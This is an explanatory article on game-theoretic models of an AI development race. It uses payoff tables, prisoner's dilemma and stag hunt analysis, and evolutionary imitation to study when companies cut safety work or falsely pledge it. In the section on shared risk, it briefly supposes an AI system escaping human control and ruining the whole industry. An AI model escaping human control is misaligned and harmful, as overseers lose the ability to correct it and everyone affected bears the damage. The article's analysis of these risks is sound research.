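# Safety, unsafe development or deception: a developer's expected payoffs in an AI race

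## The race as a game

An AI race is a competition in which several developers try to be the first to build a powerful AI system, because the first to finish stands to gain much more than the rest. The developers may be companies, laboratories or states. Each can deal with safety in three ways. Under *honest safety*, a developer pledges to develop safely and does so, testing its systems before release and delaying or abandoning the ones that fail. Under *open unsafe development*, it skips this work to go faster, and has never promised otherwise. Under *deception*, it misleads its rivals, its regulators or the public by pledging or claiming safety while secretly skipping the work. Researchers also use "deception" for an AI system misleading the people who build it, which is a different problem.

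Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made such a pledge on 29 September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes.

The value of each option to a developer depends on what its rivals do. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on each other in this way, so the race is a game in that sense. The question is whether developers will all cut safety if each rationally picks the option with the best prospects for itself, given what it expects of the others, even when all of them would have preferred a safe race.

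### Speed and danger

In every model of the race, a developer that moves faster has a better chance of winning the prize, and one that skips safety work runs a greater risk of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reduces both effects to a few rules. In each round, a safe choice moved a participant one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps, but every unsafe choice also raised the participant's own risk of a setback at the end.

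In real AI development, safety competes with speed because safety work uses time, money and computing power that could have gone into faster development. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists curating data, testing systems and researching their social effects as examples of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

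Neither force is certain to operate. Askell and colleagues concede that coming first is sometimes worth little, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. The race may also have no end, so that the leader has to keep defending its position. They therefore present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the total risk only if safety research achieves enough in the extra time, because a slower laboratory spends more months operating systems at each dangerous level of capability.

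### A race between two developers

In an example with invented numbers, two developers compete for a first place worth 100 and a second place worth 20. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 60 on average. If only one cuts safety, it always finishes first. But any developer that cuts safety also has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its own payoff and leaves the other developer's unchanged.

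In game theory terms, the developers are the *players*, safe and unsafe development are their *choices*, and what each player ends up with is its *payoff*. Because chance plays a part, a developer has to compare *expected payoffs*. A choice's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. An unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, so its expected payoff is 80. In each cell below, the first number is for the developer and the second is for its rival.

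| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 80, 20 | 48, 48 |

The table has no separate row for deception because a deceiver develops as fast as an unsafe developer and runs the same risk. A false pledge matters because of what rivals believe and what happens if they discover the deception, and the table includes neither.

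A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff against a given choice by the rival. If the rival is safe, the developer's best response is to be unsafe, which yields 80 instead of 60. If the rival is unsafe, the best response is still to be unsafe, which yields 48 instead of 20. Unsafe development is therefore a *dominant choice*, meaning that its payoff is at least as high as that of any other choice whatever the rival does, and sometimes higher. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both developers choose to be unsafe. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the only equilibrium in this table, and it gives each developer 48, while each would get 60 if both were safe.

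This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested it in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. The order of the four payoffs defines the game. Defecting alone gives the highest payoff, followed by joint cooperation, joint defection and cooperating alone (here 80, 60, 48 and 20). A developer needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better for it. Trust does not help, because even a developer certain of its rival's safety would gain by cutting its own.

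A higher probability of disaster changes the payoffs in the game. The next table gives one developer's expected payoffs at three disaster probabilities, with the values of first and second place as before.

| | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, rival safe | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe, rival unsafe | 48 | 30 | 12 |

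At 50 per cent, a developer does best to be safe if its rival is safe (60 against 50), but still does best to be unsafe if its rival is unsafe (30 against 20). This is a stag hunt. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters can catch a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who keeps hunting the deer after the partner leaves to catch a hare gets nothing. The race has two equilibria in which neither developer randomises. Both developers are safe in one and unsafe in the other, and both prefer the safe one.

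At 80 per cent, safety has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Against a safe rival it yields 60, compared with 20 for unsafe development, and against an unsafe rival it yields 20, compared with 12. A certain second place is now worth more than a small chance of a better result. Safety is therefore the dominant choice, and in the only equilibrium both developers choose it.

With these prizes, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of disaster reaches 40 per cent, and safety becomes the dominant strategy when it reaches two thirds. Different prizes would change both thresholds.

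### What a developer believes about its rival

In the stag hunt, a rational developer has to guess whether its rival will be safe. Suppose the disaster probability is 50 per cent and the developer thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to be safe. Safety then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56, and unsafe development 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48, so the developer chooses safety. If it thinks its rival is only 30 per cent likely to be safe, the payoffs are 32 and 36, and it chooses unsafe development. The expected payoffs are equal when the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

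A developer needs less confidence that its rival will develop safely as the probability of disaster rises. At a disaster probability of 45 per cent, it must be at least 72 per cent sure of its rival's safety for safe development to have the higher expected payoff. At 60 per cent, about 17 per cent is enough. Game theorists call a choice in a two-choice game *risk-dominant* if it has the higher average payoff when the rival is equally likely to make either choice. Unsafe development is risk-dominant when the disaster probability is below 50 per cent. Between 40 and 50 per cent, a safe race is an equilibrium, and the better one for both developers, but a developer with no idea what its rival will do should still choose unsafe development.

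Askell and colleagues make the same calculation with variables instead of numbers, and derive five conditions that favour cooperation. The first is confidence that the other developer will cooperate. The other four correspond to the cells of the table: a larger gain when both are safe, a smaller loss for a developer that is safe when the other is not, a smaller gain for one that is unsafe when the other is safe, and a worse result when both are unsafe. They also observe that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change in payoffs or beliefs that solved a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

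Writers disagree about which game real developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes, and rejects, a case for racing that treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what people can do) as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites others who call it a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because a race brings threats such as loss of control and war between great powers. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), the answer depends on the level of risk. A firm keeps developing at low risk whatever its rival does, but at high risk it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops.

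One argument that the AI race is a stag hunt begins from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks are weaker evidence for a stag hunt than they look, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer restraint by all to restraint by none. In a stag hunt, developers need assurance that their rivals have stopped, but hardly any enforcement, since none of them gains by cheating once the others have stopped. Someone who wants enforcement presumably expects developers to be tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

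### Private and shared risk

In the game so far, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. This is *private risk*, and an example might be a failed product or a lost lawsuit. Under *shared risk*, the disaster also harms the developer's rivals, as when an AI system escapes human control and ends the whole industry. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) measure how widely risk is shared by the fraction of its payoff that a safe developer loses when an unsafe rival has a disaster. This fraction is zero when risk is purely private and one when it is fully shared.

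Sharing the risk of disaster can make developers take less care. Safety was dominant in the race with an 80 per cent disaster probability. If the risk is fully shared, however, a safe developer with an unsafe rival keeps its 20 only if the rival avoids disaster, so its expected payoff is 4. If it also develops unsafely, its expected payoff is 12, provided that the chance of disaster stays at 80 per cent. Unsafe development is once more the best response to an unsafe rival, and the game is a stag hunt again. Raising the probability further does not help, because the payoffs of 20 for safety and 60 for unsafe development are both multiplied by the same chance of avoiding disaster, which cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar cancellation for the timing of deployment, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not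 deter the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

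The cancellation in the two-developer race holds only if a second careless developer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each unsafe developer brings a separate 80 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins both. Two unsafe developers then avoid disaster only 4 per cent of the time, and each expects 2.4. Staying safe against an unsafe rival still gives 4, so safety is dominant again. The published models differ on this point. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger depend only on the leading firm, however close behind the other may be. In Gan's model, every laboratory is a source of danger to all the others.

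### Where the models came from

Economists had studied races for patents and new products since the late 1970s, but in their models research did not endanger the competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) added the risk of disaster in a formal model of the AI race. In this static model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and a team that skimps on safety is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. In work from 2019 and 2020, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts turned the race into a repeated game. Their developers choose between safe and unsafe development each round, and some practise *conditional safety*, starting out safe and then copying the rival's last choice. Several economic models followed in 2025 and 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms divide limited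 resources between speed and safety. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any moment, so either can respond to the other's restraint with its own.

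## How the expected payoff is computed

A developer with one rival has two cases to weigh, a safe rival and an unsafe one. Each further rival multiplies the number of cases, but the calculation stays the same. For each choice open to it, the developer goes through every combination of choices its rivals might make, multiplies the probability of that combination by the payoff it would then receive, and adds up the products:

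E(a) = Σ P(c) × π(a, c)

E(a) is the expected payoff of choice a, and c is a combination of rivals' choices. P(c) is the probability of that combination, and π(a, c) is the developer's payoff when it chooses a and its rivals choose c. *Random multi-player games* (2021) defines the expected payoff in the same way for any number of players. If the payoff also depends on luck, π(a, c) is already an average, like the 80 that an unsafe developer could expect against a safe rival in the earlier two-developer example.

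The probabilities come from what the developer believes about each rival. If rivals decide independently, the probability of a combination of choices is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* uses this form. Suppose a developer thinks the first rival is 90 per cent likely to be safe and the second is 60 per cent likely. Both are safe with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, only the first with probability 0.36, only the second with probability 0.06, and neither with probability 0.04.

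The list of combinations grows quickly. Four rivals with two choices each can combine in 16 ways, and if each can also deceive, in 81. It is much shorter when the rivals are alike, meaning that each is unsafe with the same probability r and the payoff depends only on how many are unsafe, not on which ones. With N developers in the race there are N − 1 rivals, and the sum needs one term for each possible number j of unsafe rivals:

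E(a) = Σ C(N − 1, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(N − 1 − j) × π(a, j), for j from 0 to N − 1

C(N − 1, j) is the number of ways to pick j of the N − 1 rivals. With four rivals, it is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 as j goes from 0 to 4. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, use this binomial sum for any game with two choices and interchangeable opponents.

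In the AI race, r has to cover every rival that skips safety work, whether or not it promised to do that work. If a developer thinks each rival has a 20 per cent chance of being openly unsafe and a 30 per cent chance of deceiving, r is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The payoff for a developer that deceives needs further terms for its broken pledge.

### Payoffs in a repeated race

The rule requires payoffs as inputs. Several later models take them from Han and colleagues' repeated race, which has three components.

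The first part of the payoff is income during the race. In each round, the developers sell the AI products they have so far and split the market's total value, b, in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays c for safety work, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed, s, and pays nothing. The usual values are b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers then get 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones get 4/2 = 2 each. If only one is safe, their speeds add up to 2.5, so the safe developer gets 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 and the unsafe one gets 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4.

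The second component is the prize B, which goes to whoever first completes W steps of development. Here B is 10,000 and W is 100. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and take 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, about 67. Against a safe rival, it takes the whole prize and the rival gets none of it. This adds sB/W to the unsafe developer's average payoff, or 150 for each round of the shorter race, as Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Two unsafe developers split the prize over the same 67 rounds and get 75 each per round.

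The last component is the risk of a disaster, in which a developer loses everything, including its market income. For a developer that is unsafe in every round, this happens with probability p_r, so its expected payoff is its whole income multiplied by p = 1 − p_r. A developer that is unsafe in half of the rounds runs half the risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) combines the components as follows, without the original model's chance of being found out.

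| | Average payoff per round | With the values above |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, rival safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 50 + 1 = 51 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | p × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (150 + 2.4)p = 152.4p |
| Unsafe, rival unsafe | p × [sB/(2W) + b/2] | (75 + 2)p = 77p |

Nearly all of each large payoff comes from the prize, so conditional safety hardly helps a developer whose rival is always unsafe. The developer gets 0.6 in the first round, before it starts copying the rival, and 2 in every later round, for an average of about 1.98. It still doesn't win the prize, because it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up.

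### How sure a developer must be

Take a disaster probability of 70 per cent, so that p = 0.3. An unsafe developer then expects 45.7 against a safe rival and 23.1 against an unsafe one. Let q be the probability that the rival is safe. The two expected payoffs are

safe: 51q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 50.4q

unsafe: 0.3 × [152.4q + 77(1 − q)] = 23.1 + 22.6q

Safety and unsafe development have equal expected payoffs when q, the probability a developer assigns to its rival being safe, is about 0.81. At q = 0.5, the developer expects 25.8 from safety and 34.4 from unsafe development, so it should develop unsafely. At q = 0.9, it expects 46.0 and 43.5, so it should be safe.

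The required confidence that the rival is safe is high because staying safe against an unsafe rival lowers the developer's payoff by 22.5, while cutting safety against a safe rival lowers it by only about 5. Staying safe therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the odds of a safe rival are better than about four to one.

Sharing the risk of disaster makes almost no difference here. If an unsafe rival's disaster also wipes out the safe developer, the safe developer's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.18, and the required confidence remains at 81 per cent. The effect is small because a safe developer that loses this race gets almost nothing anyway, whereas second place was worth 20 in the earlier example.

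### Averages and totals

All these figures are averages per round, which greatly affects the results. Speed helps an unsafe developer twice, because it wins the developer the prize and means the winnings are divided by 67 rounds instead of 100. Averaging makes sense for a developer that can enter another race as soon as it finishes this one, or that values early money very highly. For a developer that cares only about its total from a single race, the payoffs are 5,100 when both developers are safe, 40 when it is safe and its rival is unsafe, 10,160p when it is unsafe and its rival is safe, and 5,133p when both are unsafe.

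Under this calculation, two unsafe developers get hardly more than two safe ones even if disaster is impossible. If the probability of disaster is 70 per cent, safe development has the higher expected payoff once the rival is 42 per cent likely to be safe. The change in calculation alone lowers this threshold from 81 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han use total payoffs. Their race also has no finishing line. It lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each completed round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead when it ends wins 100. Speed affects only who wins, not how long the race lasts. The round payoffs are the same as before.

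| | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|
| Safe, rival safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | (100 + 9 × 2.4)p = 121.6p |
| Unsafe, rival unsafe | (50 + 9 × 2)p = 68p |

With p = 0.3, safe development has a higher expected payoff than unsafe development in this race once the rival is 40 per cent likely to be safe. This threshold is close to the 42 per cent in the other race when a developer counts total payoffs.

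Using the average length of nine rounds gives the right answer only because these totals rise linearly with the number of rounds. That stops being true when developers respond to each other. Suppose each copies its rival's last choice, but one starts safe and the other unsafe. They then swap choices every round. After an even number of rounds they are level and share the prize, but after an odd number the one that started unsafe is half a step ahead and takes it all. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore simulated 10,000 races for each pairing that involves such strategies and averaged the results.

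### Five developers

With more than two developers, each developer's income in a round depends on the combined speed of all of them. If k of the N developers are safe, the combined speed is k + s(N − k). A safe developer gets b/(k + s(N − k)) − c, and an unsafe one gets sb/(k + s(N − k)). *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) keeps b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 in races of two to five developers.

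The prize matters far more than the small round payoffs. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, five safe developers each get 20 per round from the prize. If any developer is unsafe, the safe ones get none of it and the unsafe ones share 150 per round, provided they avoid disaster. The next table leaves out the round payoffs and sets r = 0.5, so each of the four rivals is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

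| Unsafe rivals | Probability | Payoff if safe | Payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 20 | 150p |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0 | 75p |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | 50p |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0 | 37.5p |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 30p |

The expected payoff is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. It is 1.25 for safety and 58.1p for unsafe development, where p is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the probability of disaster is 70 per cent, p is 0.3 and the expected payoff of unsafe development is 17.4, about fourteen times that of safety.

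For any other r, safety earns about

20 × (1 − r)^4

since it pays only if all four rivals are safe. Unsafe development earns about

150p × [1 − (1 − r)^5] / (5r)

This formula follows from the binomial sum, but it can be derived more quickly by treating all five developers, including this one, as unsafe with probability r. At least one of them is then unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − r)^5, in which case the unsafe developers share 150p. Their expected total is therefore 150p[1 − (1 − r)^5], and since the five are alike, each can expect a fifth of it before anyone has chosen. A developer receives a share only if it is unsafe, which happens with probability r, so dividing by r gives its expected share once it has chosen to be unsafe.

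Repeating the calculation for smaller races, again with r = 0.5 and a 70 per cent probability of disaster, shows that the payoffs fall as rivals join.

| Developers | Chance that all rivals are safe | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 1.25 | 17.4 |

When the number of developers rises from two to five, the expected payoff of unsafe development roughly halves, while that of safe development falls to a twentieth of what it was. Each new rival reduces a safe developer's share of the prize and also halves its chance of getting a share at all. An unsafe developer splits the prize with any other unsafe ones, but it always gets something unless disaster strikes. Han and colleagues find that larger races are more prone to unsafe development, and they give the same reason, that a larger group is more likely to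 contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

At this level of risk, even a developer certain that all four rivals are safe has a higher expected payoff from cutting safety (45) than from developing safely (20). With a single rival, the same approximation gave 45 for cutting safety and 50 for developing safely.

Including the round payoffs would raise the expected payoff for unsafe development only slightly, from 58.1p to 59.1p. The change for safety is proportionally larger, from 1.25 to about 0.9, because five safe developers sharing a market of 4 get 0.8 each, which does not cover the safety cost of 1, and a safe developer among faster rivals loses more. In some of their five-team calculations, Han and colleagues set b at 6, which is just enough for five safe developers to profit in each round.

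A more serious weakness is the assumption that rivals decide independently. Real developers react to the same news, investors and regulators. Suppose the four rivals always move together, with a 50 per cent chance that all are safe and a 50 per cent chance that all are unsafe. Each rival is still unsafe with probability 0.5, but the expected payoff from safety rises from 1.25 to 10, and that from unsafe development rises from 17.4 to 27. Unsafe development is still the better choice, but by a factor of less than three. A developer that multiplies separate probabilities when its rivals follow one another will therefore underestimate the payoff from safety.

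The number of rivals may also be uncertain, for instance if some projects are secret. *Random multi-player games* covers this case by averaging over the number of opponents as well as their choices. The developer has to average the payoffs for each possible number of rivals, because the payoff at the average number can be different. At r = 0.5, a safe developer that is equally likely to have one rival or three expects (25 + 3.1)/2, or about 14. With exactly two rivals, the average number, it would expect only 8.3.

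### From beliefs to populations

Han, Pereira and their co-workers use evolutionary game theory instead of giving their developers beliefs. This method follows a population of players over time as the more successful choices spread by imitation. Their populations typically have 100 developers, some always safe and some always unsafe, who are matched at random to race. The probability of meeting a safe rival is therefore the share of safe developers in the population, apart from a small correction because no developer can meet itself.

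If k of Z developers are safe, the average payoffs are

safe: [(k − 1) × 51 + (Z − k) × 0.6] / (Z − 1)

unsafe: p × [k × 152.4 + (Z − k − 1) × 77] / (Z − 1)

These are the formulas for the two-developer race with counts in place of q. At a disaster probability of 70 per cent and Z = 100, safety does better once 82 of the 100 developers are safe. Apart from the correction, this is the same result as for a belief of 81 per cent.

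For larger races, the model draws groups of N from the population. If the population is very large, the expected payoff is again the binomial sum, with r now the share of unsafe developers. Peña and colleagues interpret their formula this way. In a small population, each draw changes the mix of developers left, so the weights come from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. A safe developer in a population of 100, half of them unsafe, has a 5.6 per cent chance of drawing four safe rivals, compared with 6.25 per cent in an infinite population.

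Payoffs then determine who copies whom. The model repeatedly picks two developers, A and B, with average payoffs f_A and f_B, and A takes over B's choice with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence imitation. In the two-developer race with an evenly split population, a safe developer averages a payoff of 25.5 and an unsafe one 34.5. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* uses β = 0.01, at which the safe developer copies the unsafe one 52 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 71 per cent with β = 0.1 and to almost 100 per cent with β = 1, the value Cimpeanu and colleagues use. Developers also occasionally switch at random, so a choice that has died out can return.

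Developers in such a population don't calculate expected payoffs, but the choice with the higher average payoff still tends to spread, as it would if they did. Whichever of safe and unsafe development has the higher average payoff when the population is split evenly between them is called risk dominant. In a large population, developers who make the risk-dominant choice are more likely to take over a population making the other choice than the reverse.

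This picture may not fit the AI industry well. The industry has a handful of leading developers, not a hundred, and the model's kind of imitation requires many races in which developers can see who did well, which a race for a single decisive prize doesn't provide. The assumption that developers meet at random also affects the results. Cimpeanu and colleagues replaced random meetings with fixed networks, in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. Little changed on a regular grid, where each developer has four neighbours. On networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development became much rarer at almost all the levels of risk and speed they tried, although the payoffs in each race were the same.

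### Which inputs can be measured

The calculation needs values for b, c, s, B, W, p_r, the number of rivals and their likely choices. Some of these can be measured, at least roughly. A developer knows its own sales and what it spends on safety staff, computing power and testing, and it can count its known competitors. The speed advantage is harder to measure, because it depends on how much faster the developer would have moved had it skipped the safety work. A release that waited two months for tests gives only a hint.

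The prize, the length of the race and the probability of disaster are guesses, so the numbers in this section are illustrations. Han and colleagues use a model because data on the race are not easily available, and they cite surveys in which experts disagree widely about how long the race will take. Cimpeanu and colleagues run their model with disaster probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, rather than estimating one, and with speeds from 1 to 5.

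Changing one input at a time in the two-developer race shows which guesses matter. Each change starts from the case where the probability of disaster is 70 per cent.

| Change | How likely the rival must be to be safe |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Market b doubled to 8 | 77% |
| Safety cost c doubled to 2 | 85% |
| Prize B doubled to 20,000 | 81% |
| Speed s lowered to 1.25 | 59% |
| Speed s raised to 2 | Safety never pays |
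| Disaster probability lowered to 60% | Safety never pays |
| Disaster probability raised to 80% | 42% |

Sales and safety costs, the easiest quantities to measure, barely affect whether safe or unsafe development has the higher expected payoff. The size of the prize, once it is large, also matters little, because it raises both payoffs in the same proportion. The comparison depends almost entirely on the speed advantage and the probability of disaster. A difference of ten percentage points in that probability can change which payoff is higher, and few people would claim to know it that precisely. The length of the race can also change what decides the outcome. With W = 1,000,000, the shared prize adds only 0.005 per round for two safe developers, so the round payoffs, which were negligible in the earlier cases, decide it.

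Waiting for better data may not help. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) note that to punish unsafe development only where it does harm, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed beforehand. They connect this with a problem David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control.

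In a laboratory, the experimenter sets every input except the rivals' choices, but the players still have to calculate the expected payoff. Pham and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules of the race. It looked up single-round payoffs correctly every time but got only 16.7 per cent of the expected payoffs right.

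## Which equilibria follow when the choice is safe or unsafe

In the two-developer race with a prize 100 steps away, a safe developer's average payoff per round is 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer's is 152.4p against a safe rival and 77p against an unsafe one, where p is the probability of avoiding disaster. Comparing these payoffs gives the disaster probabilities, p_r = 1 − p, at which the outcome of the race changes.

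| Statement | Condition | True when p_r is |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers prefer a safe race to an unsafe one | 51 > 77p | above 0.34 |
| Both safe is an equilibrium | 51 ≥ 152.4p | above 0.665 |
| Safety is risk-dominant | 51 + 0.6 > 152.4p + 77p | above 0.775 |
| Both unsafe is an equilibrium | 77p ≥ 0.6 | below 0.99 |

Without the small payoffs from each round, the first three thresholds become simple formulas. Two safe developers get B/(2W) each, a lone unsafe one gets psB/W, and two unsafe ones get psB/(2W) each. A safe race is therefore better for both when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, and it is an equilibrium when p_r is above 1 − 1/(2s). Safety is risk-dominant when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78.

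Han and colleagues divide races into three zones by the probability of disaster, with boundaries at 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). In the *innovation zone*, where disaster is least likely, developers earn most if all are unsafe, and imitation leads them there. In the *compliance zone*, where disaster is most likely, they earn most if all are safe, and imitation favours safety. In the *dilemma zone*, between the other two, all would earn more in a safe race, but imitation leads to an unsafe one. Han and colleagues conclude that a race to a near prize needs regulation only in the dilemma zone.

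### Two games in the dilemma zone

The threshold 1 − 1/(2s), which Han and colleagues leave out, divides the dilemma zone in two. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The next table gives an example from each part of the range. The safe developer's payoffs are 51 and 0.6 in every example.

| p_r | Unsafe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival unsafe | Zone | Game | Equilibria |
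|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Innovation | Deadlock | Both unsafe |
| 0.5 | 76.2 | 38.5 | Dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both unsafe |
| 0.7 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Dilemma | Stag hunt | Both safe, both unsafe |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Compliance | Stag hunt | Both safe, both unsafe |

In Deadlock, defecting is dominant, and both players also do better when both defect than when both cooperate. Within the dilemma zone, the prisoner's dilemma has width 1/(2s) and the stag hunt has width 1/(6s), so they take up three quarters and one quarter of the zone whatever the speed advantage s.

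The remedy differs between the two games. At a disaster probability of 50 per cent, a developer gains 25.2 per round by cutting safety, even if it is certain that its rival will be safe. Assurances therefore don't change its choice, and a safe race would be an equilibrium only if cutting safety carried a penalty of more than 25.2, about half of what a safe developer earns. At 70 per cent, a developer with a safe rival would lose 5.3 per round by cutting safety, so it needs only a good reason to believe that its rival will be safe.

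Where that belief is missing, fairly small payments can help in the stag hunt. At 70 per cent, a penalty of about 9 per round on unsafe development would make safety risk-dominant. A promise to pay a safe developer about 17 per round if its rival turns out to be unsafe would do the same, and nobody would have to pay it as long as both stayed safe. This promise would fail at 50 per cent because it doesn't reduce what a developer gains by cutting safety when its rival is safe.

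A strong enough threat of punishment can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Han and colleagues add developers that are always safe but slow down an unsafe rival, which also slows them down. Suppose such a developer is able to halt its rival completely and willing to halt itself in doing so. The unsafe developer then gets nothing, while the punisher gets −1, the cost of its safety work. Two punishers still get 51 each, so neither gains by becoming unsafe, whatever the probability of disaster. With a large prize, safety is then risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

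Developers may not choose safety even in the compliance zone, because it remains an equilibrium for both developers to be unsafe until the disaster probability reaches 99 per cent. At a disaster probability of 90 per cent, a developer still has a higher expected payoff from being unsafe if it thinks its rival is less than 17 per cent likely to be safe.

The innovation zone exists only because the model averages payoffs per round. If a developer instead counts its total payoff from a single race, a safe race is better for both developers once the disaster probability exceeds about 0.6 per cent. A safe race becomes an equilibrium at 50 per cent, and safety becomes risk-dominant at 66 per cent. The case for leaving low-risk races alone therefore depends on the value of finishing early.

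All these thresholds also assume that a developer makes one choice for the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose experimental race goes through a similar sequence of games, added a strategy that is unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival. Against a developer that is always safe, this strategy finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at almost no risk. With this strategy available, unconditional safety was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied. At the highest level, a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for both developers to be conditionally safe.

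### Why imitation favours the risk-dominant choice

The race has two equilibria between 0.665 and 0.99, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives no reason to choose one over the other. Han and colleagues choose by asking whether safe or unsafe development would spread through a population by imitation.

Suppose there are 100 developers and the probability of disaster is 70 per cent. If all of them start out unsafe, imitation works against safety until 82 are safe, so safety can spread that far only by chance. If they all start out safe, imitation begins to favour unsafe development once only about 19 are unsafe.

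Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) turn this into an exact condition in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. When random switches are rare, the relative chances of the two takeovers depend on the payoff gap between safe and unsafe developers, summed over every possible mix of the population. The gap changes by the same amount with each additional safe developer, so the sum is roughly the population size times the gap at an even split, and that gap determines risk dominance. With weak imitation (β = 0.01) and a 70 per cent disaster probability, a single unsafe developer is about 7,000 times as likely to take over a safe population as a single safe developer is to take over an unsafe one.

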